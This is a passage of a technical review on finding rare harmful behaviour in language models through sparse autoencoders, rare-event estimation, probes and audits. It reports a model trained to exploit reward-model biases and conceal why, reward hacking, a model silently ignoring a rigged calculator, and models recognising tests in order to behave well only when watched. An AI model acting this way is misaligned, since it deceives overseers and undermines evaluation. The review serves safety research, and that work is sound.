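Muhamed and colleagues describe the outcome as higher recall but lower precision. Some latents became active on a wider range of inputs, while many others became less active than in the baseline. They think the broader latents make a dictionary better at detecting rare concepts, while the narrower latents from ordinary training allow finer control over the model, which is why they used the ordinary loss for the Bias in Bios test.

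The evidence for higher recall is again the set of tokens that the latents promote. With tilting, a larger share of the covered tokens were rare in the physics papers. But the researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 100% before comparing them, so a dictionary could score higher by covering fewer common tokens, even if it covered no more rare ones. The researchers did not measure recall or precision on labelled concepts in these experiments, so the claimed trade-off is plausible but unproven.

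Tilting seems to have made the latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained each latent and then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on ten new passages. These predictions were more accurate for the tilted dictionaries than for the baseline, while dense retrieval alone was no better than the baseline.

The published explanations do not show that the tilted latents represent rare concepts. Of the first ten latents in the physics dictionary trained with a tilt of 500, only four were active on the test papers. They responded to mathematical notation, punctuation marks, commas and the digit 0 in references. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the other six may represent rare concepts that did not occur in the test set, but those latents could equally be dead.

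Muhamed and colleagues also argue theoretically that tilting should make latents more interpretable because it shortens the description of the codes. Their example has 900 common inputs and 100 rare ones. They assume that tilting raises each latent's chance of being active on a common input from 10% to 12% and lowers it on a rare input from 50% to 10%. They calculate that this shortens the description by 25.2 bits per latent, but they make an arithmetic error. Each common input needs 0.060 extra bits, not 0.031. The common inputs therefore add 54.3 bits and the rare ones remove only 53.1, so tilting makes the description slightly longer in this example.

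Tilting had little effect on how well the language model predicted text when L0 was between 85 and 100 for physics, or between 100 and 140 for toxicity. Outside these ranges, the tilted dictionaries did worse or had many inactive latents. Large tilts can also make training unstable, since a loss of 5 at a tilt of 500 means calculating $e^{2500}$, which is too large for standard floating-point formats. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials avoids this overflow without changing the weights.

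### Hard inputs, noise and missing inputs

A large error does not mean that an input is rare or dangerous. Li and colleagues note that a positive tilt magnifies outliers, and they recommend a negative one when the outliers are noise. In a language model's activations, the most extreme outliers often have no interesting meaning. Suppose that the activation at the first token of a text is 30 times as long as usual. If the autoencoder reconstructs it so well that only 1% of its squared length is missing, the squared error is still

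$$0.01 \times 30^2 = 9.$$

A rare feature of strength 1 that the dictionary misses completely adds only 1 to the error. At a tilt of 1, the first token would have almost 3,000 times the weight of an input whose only error is the missing feature. Researchers can remove or rescale extreme activations beforehand, at the risk of losing one that matters.

Engels and colleagues found that other tokens are hard to reconstruct even with wide dictionaries. Tilting the loss makes the autoencoder devote more of its latents to these tokens, even if no additional direction would help. Muhamed and colleagues tilted a loss that also includes the sparsity penalty, so a token that needs many active latents gets extra weight even if it is reconstructed well.

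Tilting can also reduce the weight of an important but weak feature. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one input in ten has a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 1. A rare feature of strength 0.3 might control what the model does, but if the dictionary misses it, the loss on an otherwise ordinary input rises by only 0.09. At a tilt of 1, this input has about a sixth of the weight it would have in the ordinary average.

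No amount of tilting helps with an input that is absent from the sample. Li and colleagues show this limit indirectly with another way of writing the loss for a positive tilt:

$$R_t=\max_q\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\ell_i-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i\log(Nq_i)\right\}.$$

The $q_i$ are weights that add up to 1. The formula chooses the weights that maximize the weighted loss minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Each $q_i$ belongs to one of the $N$ sampled inputs, so the worst case can only come from inputs already in the sample. If the sample contains no blue token and every token in it has an error of 0.01, the tilted loss is 0.01 at any tilt, whether or not the dictionary can represent blue. For blue to affect training, researchers would have to find an example of it or calculate the loss without relying on a sample.

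## Learning features from a modelled distribution instead of samples

A dictionary could learn about blue without an example of it if researchers calculated the loss from a description of how activations arise, rather than averaging it over a sample. The Alignment Research Center proposes an autoencoder that does this by carrying a probability distribution through the network one layer at a time and learning each layer's features from the distribution at the previous layer.

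### A sum of independent features

The Center treats the AI system and a detector for catastrophic outputs as one long network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Someone first has to describe the distribution of inputs. At each layer, the method then searches a chosen family of distributions for the one that best matches the result of applying that layer to the previous distribution. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is the probability that the last distribution gives to an output of 1.

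The simplest choice is to treat every layer's activations as Gaussian, which requires only their means and covariances. But a Gaussian can fit most of a distribution well and its tails badly, and rare events depend on the tails. Hilton reports that the Center's researchers had this problem when they modelled the final outputs of small transformers as Gaussian.

Like an ordinary autoencoder, the modified one describes a layer's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions, but it gives each feature's strength its own probability distribution, independent of the others. For a rare feature, nearly all the probability is at zero. If $P$ is the resulting distribution of activations and $g$ is the next layer, then $g(P)$ is the distribution of that layer's outputs. These outputs are usually no longer sums of independent features. The method therefore searches for new directions and strength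 distributions that together form a distribution $P'$ as close to $g(P)$ as possible. $P'$ is then the starting point for the following layer.

### KL divergence and the variational bound

To measure closeness, the Center uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when one distribution describes another badly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{P'(x)}\right].$$

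It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of inputs and the model puts its frequency at 20%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}\approx 0.037.$$

If the model ruled out something that does happen, the divergence would be infinite.

To calculate $P'(x)$ directly, one would have to add up every combination of strengths that could have produced $x$, which takes far too long. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson (2024), in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, the technical paper behind the proposal, avoid this with a standard inequality. An encoder looks at $x$ and gives a probability distribution $Q(z\mid x)$ over the strengths $z$ that may have produced it. Whatever the encoder's answer,

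$$-\log P'(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid x)\,\|\,P'(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\log P'(x\mid z)\big].$$

The left side is large when the model gives $x$ a low probability. Averaged over $g(P)$, it differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that does not depend on $P'$, so lowering one lowers the other. On the right, the first term measures how far the encoder's strengths are from those expected under the model, and the second measures how poorly the encoder's strengths explain $x$. Training adjusts the features and the encoder together to lower the average of the right side, which is called the variational bound.

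For example, suppose a feature is on 1% of the time, and a certain activation occurs 90% of the time when it is on and 10% of the time when it is off. The activation's overall probability is 0.108, so the left side is 2.23. If the encoder gives a 50% chance that the feature was on, the right side is 2.82. If it gives the correct chance, 8.3%, the right side is also 2.23.

The ordinary sparse autoencoder's loss is a special case of this bound. Suppose that the encoder commits to a single code $z$, the reconstruction errors are Gaussian with variance $\rho$, and the strengths follow an exponential distribution with rate $\mu$. The bound is then, apart from a constant,

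$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + 2\rho\mu\,\|z\|_1\Big),$$

which is the usual squared error plus an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 2\rho\mu$. The important change in the modified autoencoder is therefore in how it averages the loss.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a computer can calculate this average to any chosen precision without running any inputs. Each latent's encoder uses only a few weighted sums of the entries of $x$. Because the strengths are independent, the computer can find the distribution of each sum by adding the features one at a time, an operation called convolution.

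The theorem applies only if each step of the network is nonlinear in at most one direction, as if it contained a single neuron, so an MLP layer with 1,000 neurons would take about 1,000 steps. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of weighted sums per latent. If the computer tracks 100 possible values for each quantity, one weighted sum and the neuron's own reading give 10,000 combinations, while five weighted sums and that reading give a trillion. Christiano and colleagues describe the method's current applicability as fairly narrow.

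### An event that no sample contains

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a simple case in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each true on one input in a million. We can represent each condition as a feature with strength 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer adds the three strengths, subtracts 2.5 and sets negative results to zero. Because the conditions are independent, convolving the distributions of the three strengths gives the whole distribution of their sum.

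| Conditions present | Probability | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999997 | 0 |
| One | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Two | $3\times10^{-12}$ | 0 |
| Three | $10^{-18}$ | 0.5 |

Seeing the neuron respond once would take about $10^{18}$ random inputs, but estimating the three separate frequencies would take only about three million. A sample of 8 billion tokens has about a one in 125 million chance of containing the event, so an ordinary autoencoder would almost certainly miss it. In the calculated loss, the last row of the table contributes a term with a weight of $10^{-18}$, so training very slightly favors representing the neuron's output.

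The method still depends on the description of the inputs. If that description left out one of the three conditions, the last row would have a probability of zero, and the event would be missing from every later layer too.

As in the earlier example with 20 features, multiplying the frequencies gives the wrong answer if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose that one input in 10 million is a kind of document in which all three conditions hold. Each condition's frequency can still be one in a million, because these documents account for only a tenth of its appearances. But the three conditions now occur together at least 100 billion times as often as multiplication predicts. The three million samples that were enough to estimate the separate frequencies have only a 26% chance of including such a document.

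If the model had a feature for this kind of document, the estimate would be accurate again, because the conditions would be independent once that feature was accounted for. The Center therefore describes its method as a search for approximately independent features. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having such features.

### A loss that is still an average

The Center's own main objection is that KL divergence is an expectation, so rare events affect it very little. Suppose the new model underestimates the probability of the event in the table by a factor of a million, putting it at $10^{-24}$. This adds about $1.3\times10^{-17}$ to the divergence. Putting a common feature's frequency at 10.1% instead of 10% adds about $5.5\times10^{-6}$, roughly 430 billion times as much. With a limited number of latents, training would correct the common feature's frequency and leave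 the catastrophe's probability a million times too low.

This is why the Center doubts that its autoencoder would learn the "lethality" feature mentioned earlier. Calculating the loss solves the problem of events missing from the sample, but it does not stop common features from taking up the latents.

The Center would like to replace KL divergence with a loss that responds to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but it considers how to define such a loss a major open question. A tilted loss is one candidate, since a modelled distribution can include the rare event even if no sample does. But a tilted loss would still give extra weight to harmless activations that are hard to model.

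### What layer-by-layer modelling gets wrong

The Center also considers modelling one layer after another fundamentally flawed, because each layer's distribution describes what values the activations take but not how the network computed them. Suppose $h$ is a complicated function that gives 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern that the model of activations can detect. The first layer receives $x$ and passes on $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer recomputes $h(x)$ and outputs 1 if the result equals the value it received.

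The network always outputs 1, because it compares $h(x)$ with itself. But the model of the first layer cannot represent the link between $x$ and $h(x)$, so it treats $h(x)$ as a coin flip independent of $x$. When the second layer calculates $h(x)$ again, the model treats the result as another independent coin flip, so it estimates a probability of 0.5 that the two match. If a network made 20 such comparisons with unrelated functions and caused a catastrophe only when all of them matched, the estimate would be about one in a million, although the catastrophe would happen every time.

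To fix this, a method would have to detect that both layers calculate the same thing, which means modelling all the layers together. In a real run of the network, the activations at every layer follow from one input, but a joint model might give some probability to inconsistent activations, which are combinations that no input can produce. If the network contains a check that its layers agree, the check always passes in a real run, but such a model would predict that it sometimes fails. The resulting estimate could be wrong by any amount.

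Allowing only consistent activations has a different drawback. The model then describes the network's behaviour on some actual distribution of inputs, so it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if that distribution includes a catastrophic input. The Center gives the example of a function that has an even chance of being zero everywhere or of giving 1 for exactly one of $N$ inputs, where it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 on a random input is $1/(2N)$. But a consistent model generally has to give a probability of zero, because the input that produces a 1, if there is one, is too hard to find. The Center therefore suggests modelling only some properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, instead of a full distribution, even if no distribution could have exactly those values.

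### Estimating rare outputs of small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested simpler methods on trained transformers. They used eight types of random input, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words in random order. For most combinations of model and input type, they chose 256 rare tokens and used each method to estimate how likely each token was to be the model's top prediction. They finalised the methods using four of the input types before testing them on the other four.

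Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is an input's original probability and $q(x)$ its new one, each input that produces the event counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of an occurrence. Suppose the new distribution raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 1%. The event would occur about 655 times among 65,536 inputs, and each occurrence would count as roughly a ten-millionth. Dividing the total by 65,536 gives an estimate of about one in a billion, the original probability.

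- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes an input token more likely if, on average, it raises the score of the target token. It treats each position in the input separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) starts from a random input and changes one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

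The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or scores on ordinary random inputs, without needing to find an input that produces the event.

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation into a part along one important direction and a part containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. From 65,536 activations this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting method avoids having to check them one by one.
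- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates how often the gap closes. Wu and Hilton included it as a simple baseline.

To score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$, they used the Itakura–Saito loss:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities. An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion, while one ten times too high gives only 1.4. An estimate of zero would give an infinite loss, and several methods often estimated zero. The researchers therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. The table gives the average loss after this adjustment, where lower is better.

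| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling. Importance sampling did best at every model size. Of the two importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the one-layer model, while MHIS did slightly better with two layers and clearly better with four, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The ranking varied with the type of input. For example, QLD beat MHIS on Spanish words at all three sizes.

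QLD improved with many more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of the importance sampling methods. The researchers attribute this to QLD's assumption of independence.

Importance sampling is also limited, because it has to find inputs that produce the event. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random. A model could likewise contain a trigger that no search would find.

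Training a model to reduce an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding harmful inputs and training on them, as adversarial training already does. Training to reduce an estimate from activations could be a new way to remove the behaviour. However, neither QLD nor GLD uses learned features or activations from layers before the last, so the experiments did not test the modified autoencoder.

### Scoring the estimates without adjustment

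The adjustment for zeros matters because nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison on the same benchmark using a loss that needs no adjustment because it stays finite when an estimate is zero. A setting in the loss controls how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

The paper also introduces another activation-based method, GA-AMLS, which breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations from a fitted distribution and ranks them by how close the target is to being the top prediction. It then discards the lowest, copies the rest and moves the copies at random, without letting them fall below the cut-off. It repeats this with higher and higher cut-offs, then multiplies the shares kept in each round to estimate the event's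 probability. If half were kept each time, 30 rounds would reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

When overestimates and underestimates are penalised about equally, GA-AMLS beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalised much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often gave zero for these tokens. The earlier finding that importance sampling works best therefore depends partly on the adjustment.

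GA-AMLS has some of the same weaknesses as the Center's framework. It first transforms activations to remove correlations between their coordinates, then fits a distribution that treats the coordinates as independent, although other kinds of dependence can remain. The method can also reach activations that no text would produce. Some of its estimates were far too low, most visibly for hexadecimal strings, because the fitted distribution had the wrong tails. The benchmark is noisy for the rarest events, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the sample that provides the true values.

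### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 the Center has organised its research around a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want a network's average output and have time for $N$ runs. If the output has variance $V$, the average of $N$ random runs has an expected squared error of $V/N$. According to the principle, a "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in about the same time if it is given a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation would be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use. It could be as long as the network and still count as short, and it could be just as unreadable to people.

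A mechanistic method derives its estimate from how the network works and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have no formal definition of such a method, but they give an example. Suppose a rough calculation puts a network's average output at zero, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. Without an explanation of why the network outputs 1, a mechanistic method would add only those 100 cases to its total, giving an average of $100/2^n$ for inputs of $n$ bits. This caution is useful if a network behaves well on every tested input but might not on others.

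An explanation could defeat the purpose by just stating the answer, so the Center requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network. A short explanation could not list all the answers.

The principle requires only that a method match sampling, because some networks have no structure to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases, there is little to do but check as many as possible. Estimating such averages accurately for every possible function is also NP-hard, and researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve NP-hard problems. The Center hopes a method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, as with the three independent conditions.

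In 2025 the Alignment Research Center had a method that was competitive with sampling for estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of each of several randomly placed planes. It has since extended this work to a wider class of problems that involve averages of random products.

### Beating sampling on random networks

The Center's clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies MLPs with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Its method tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how a distribution departs from one.

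The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn. Gaussian layer-by-layer modelling stops at second-order cumulants, but this method can include higher orders if more precision is needed. The researchers prove that, for a fixed number of layers, certain activation functions and a small enough target error, the best version of the method takes less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width.

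They then tested it on networks with 256 neurons per layer, giving it and sampling the same amount of computation. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's, and with four, about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Computation here is measured in arithmetic operations. In the current software, minor operations that the researchers have not optimised take up most of the running time.

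The advantage extended to rare events. In this test, an event was a neuron's reading above 3 after three hidden layers. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. It remained the best of the methods tested down to probabilities of about two in 100 million. Sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than always answering zero once the probability is below about one in 5,700.

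Networks can also be trained using these estimates. The researchers trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using calculated estimates of the loss instead of samples. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

Cumulants are not features, so this result does not show that a calculated loss would lead to a better dictionary. The result is closer to the Center's suggestion of keeping only some properties of the activations.

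### From random to trained networks

Several methods now beat plain sampling, but only in limited settings. Cumulants work on random MLPs. Importance sampling, QLD and GA-AMLS work on transformers with one to four layers, for single-token outputs and inputs made of independent tokens. For larger language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They steer the model towards harmful answers, then correct for the steering, which takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. Their method does not search for unknown prompts that trigger harm. None of these methods trains a dictionary of features on a modelled distribution.

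Trained networks are harder because training selects the weights. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work for a two-layer MLP with a trained second layer, since the high-order cumulants this method leaves out may be the largest. By late 2025, the researchers had partly worked out a different solution for networks with a very wide hidden layer.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is one researcher's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's plan as of 2026. The Center wants to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, and use this record to improve an estimate of how often the network will cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate. Inspecting the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing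 beyond its behaviour.

According to the account, the step of finding structure and using it is still undeveloped. The Center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and the researcher says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

The plan also has to handle real inputs, which do not follow a simple formula like a Gaussian. The Center is willing to learn their distribution from samples because, in its view, nothing has shaped the world's data to look safe, whereas training may have shaped a model that way. It would combine the samples with prior assumptions about the inputs, then calculate what the network does with the resulting distribution. The assumptions would have to cover any kind of input too rare to appear in the samples.

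## Whether learned features help to find rare harmful behaviour

The methods that estimate rare events don't yet produce a dictionary of features, so an investigator has to use one learned from samples. Whether an incomplete dictionary is good enough depends on the task. The task may be to detect an already named harm, such as requests for help with a weapon, to discover a harmful behaviour nobody has thought of, or to predict where a model will fail on untried inputs. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on detection and discovery, but the main work on prediction doesn't use a dictionary.

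### Detecting a harm that someone has named

The usual tool for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from examples labelled as having or lacking the property of interest. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so it learns one direction in activation space. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can instead pick a few latents that respond differently to the two groups and train the classifier on those alone. If the latents match concepts that the language model uses, this should help most when examples are scarce, because the classifier has a few meaningful inputs instead of thousands of raw numbers.

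In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They trained ordinary classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B, and autoencoder probes on up to 128 latents from the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score.

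They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, reducing one class to 5% of the data, or giving up to half of the examples the wrong label. The autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings.

Ordinary probes also performed better when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms with no language specified, detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

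Anthropic earlier reported that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage over ordinary probes on a biology task. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the ordinary probes in that comparison were too weak. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a text, autoencoder probes did better on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used each latent's highest value over the whole text, but fell to 8.7% when the researchers also let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to attend to.

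In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison on harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks.

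Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. No single latent could fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to those conversations made no significant difference, so a lack of relevant examples is probably not the whole explanation.

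A probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations. This suggests the dictionary discarded some information about harmful intent, as well as spreading the rest over many latents. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary missed a feature for harmful intent or the model has no such feature and the probe found a useful mixture of others. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

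These tests did not involve rare harms. The rarest class in the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues made up 5% of the data. AUC also does not depend on how common the harm is. With an AUC of 0.99, an average of 1% of harmless inputs score higher than a harmful one. If one input in a million is harmful, someone reading from the highest score down would read about 10,000 harmless inputs before reaching it.

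Probes take little enough compute to run continuously. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time and at large scale. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. For a harm that someone can name and give examples of, the evidence favours an ordinary probe over a dictionary of learned features.

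### Concepts that nobody specified

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. A researcher has to choose a concept, such as basketball players, before training a probe to detect it. But a researcher may instead want to know which concepts make people click on a headline. They cannot train a probe for a concept they have not identified, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary gives them a list of candidates to check against the click data.

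Peng, Movva and colleagues also argue that probes do better on known concepts because a dictionary computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. They accept a second negative result, from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), who tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected these concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did, and prompting or fine-tuning worked better for making a model write about them. The successes that Peng, Movva and colleagues cite involve unknown concepts. Researchers have used dictionaries to find concepts that predict clicks on headlines or the party of a speaker in Congress, and to find out what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

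The teams that reported negative results also made unexpected discoveries with autoencoders. Smith and colleagues noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before the main test. Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the best latents for telling human texts from ChatGPT texts in a dataset responded to full stops. The ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. They could have found this without an autoencoder, because an ordinary probe they ran on 2.8 million tokens of other text responded most strongly to punctuation.

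When Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown", they mean that the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question. The concept need not be rare, and may be as familiar as surprise. Research on headlines also has a measured outcome, the number of clicks each headline received, so the researcher can look for latents that predict it. A harmful behaviour that has never occurred provides no such outcome. The investigator would have to read the latents' labels and guess which latents could lead to harm, and the dictionary might not contain the relevant one.

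### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Researchers can test discovery more directly by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an investigator who doesn't know about it can find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had built for this purpose. The model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

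In an earlier audit by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents investigated a model whose training data included planted documents. The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when they had one trained on text without the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the successful autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated search tool for incriminating training documents.

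This result is close to a real case of the sampling problem. Other researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias in this model, so the model had learned the concept. But the autoencoder trained on other text did not learn a clear latent for it, even though the concept affected the model's answers to ordinary questions about recipes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an autoencoder trained on general text and a newer investigator, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the investigator had to discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models, not just that it had odd habits. Adding the autoencoder did not reliably improve the investigator's success, whichever other tools it had. The investigator found latents for individual habits, including the chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them. When it could search only the text from the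 model's first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost at once.

In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, latents helped to explain a behaviour that testers had already seen. The testers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each latent contributed to the answer. The model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. Latents for "ends in 91" were already active when it read the problem, and they outweighed the latents for the calculator's result.

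### Natural language autoencoders

In the audit of the planted motive, a tool that describes activations in words succeeded where the sparse autoencoder did not. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $t$ the description, the loss is

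$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim V(x)}\,\|x-R(t)\|^2.$$

This is the same squared error that a sparse autoencoder minimises, with text in place of the code $z$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions leading to a small error. The loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early runs began to produce garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. After this step, the models explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

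With this tool, the investigator could identify the planted motive without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations along the answer. Some descriptions included the explanation that the behaviour was an example of known reward-model biases. This explanation appeared most often at the marker that opens the model's reply. In separate tests, descriptions sometimes included the name of the Oxford study, even though the tool's training text contained none of the planted documents.

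The starting weights probably explain this. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the audited model, so it inherits whatever that model learned from the documents. A sparse autoencoder usually starts from random weights and learns only from its sample. But the inherited information also makes the verbalizer's descriptions harder to interpret, because it might mention the Oxford study even when the activation it is describing does not encode it.

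The result has other limits. It comes from one model with a planted motive that ordinary prompts could trigger. The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the investigator found. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, its descriptions included individual biases but not the general idea. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, though they checked the rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

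Training still minimises an average error over sampled text, about 95% of which resembles ordinary pretraining data. Describing a one-in-a-billion activation badly hardly changes that average, so a good description would depend on generalisation. The tool also needs an activation to describe, and those that would follow the 2032 trigger do not exist yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger.

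The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a particular Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Checking for recurrence is less useful for a rare danger, because a true signal that appears at a single token looks the same as a false detail.

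Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation is also impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so researchers have to choose which activations to describe. In one experiment, they described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript to see whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested. A model that recognises tests could behave well in them and badly elsewhere. They found signs of this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. But in an evaluation where the model sometimes did state its suspicion, the descriptions revealed it less often than the transcripts did, because the suspicion occupied only a small part of a long answer. A sample of 50 random tokens has only about a 40% chance of including a signal that is present on 1% of tokens.

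### Reading neurons directly

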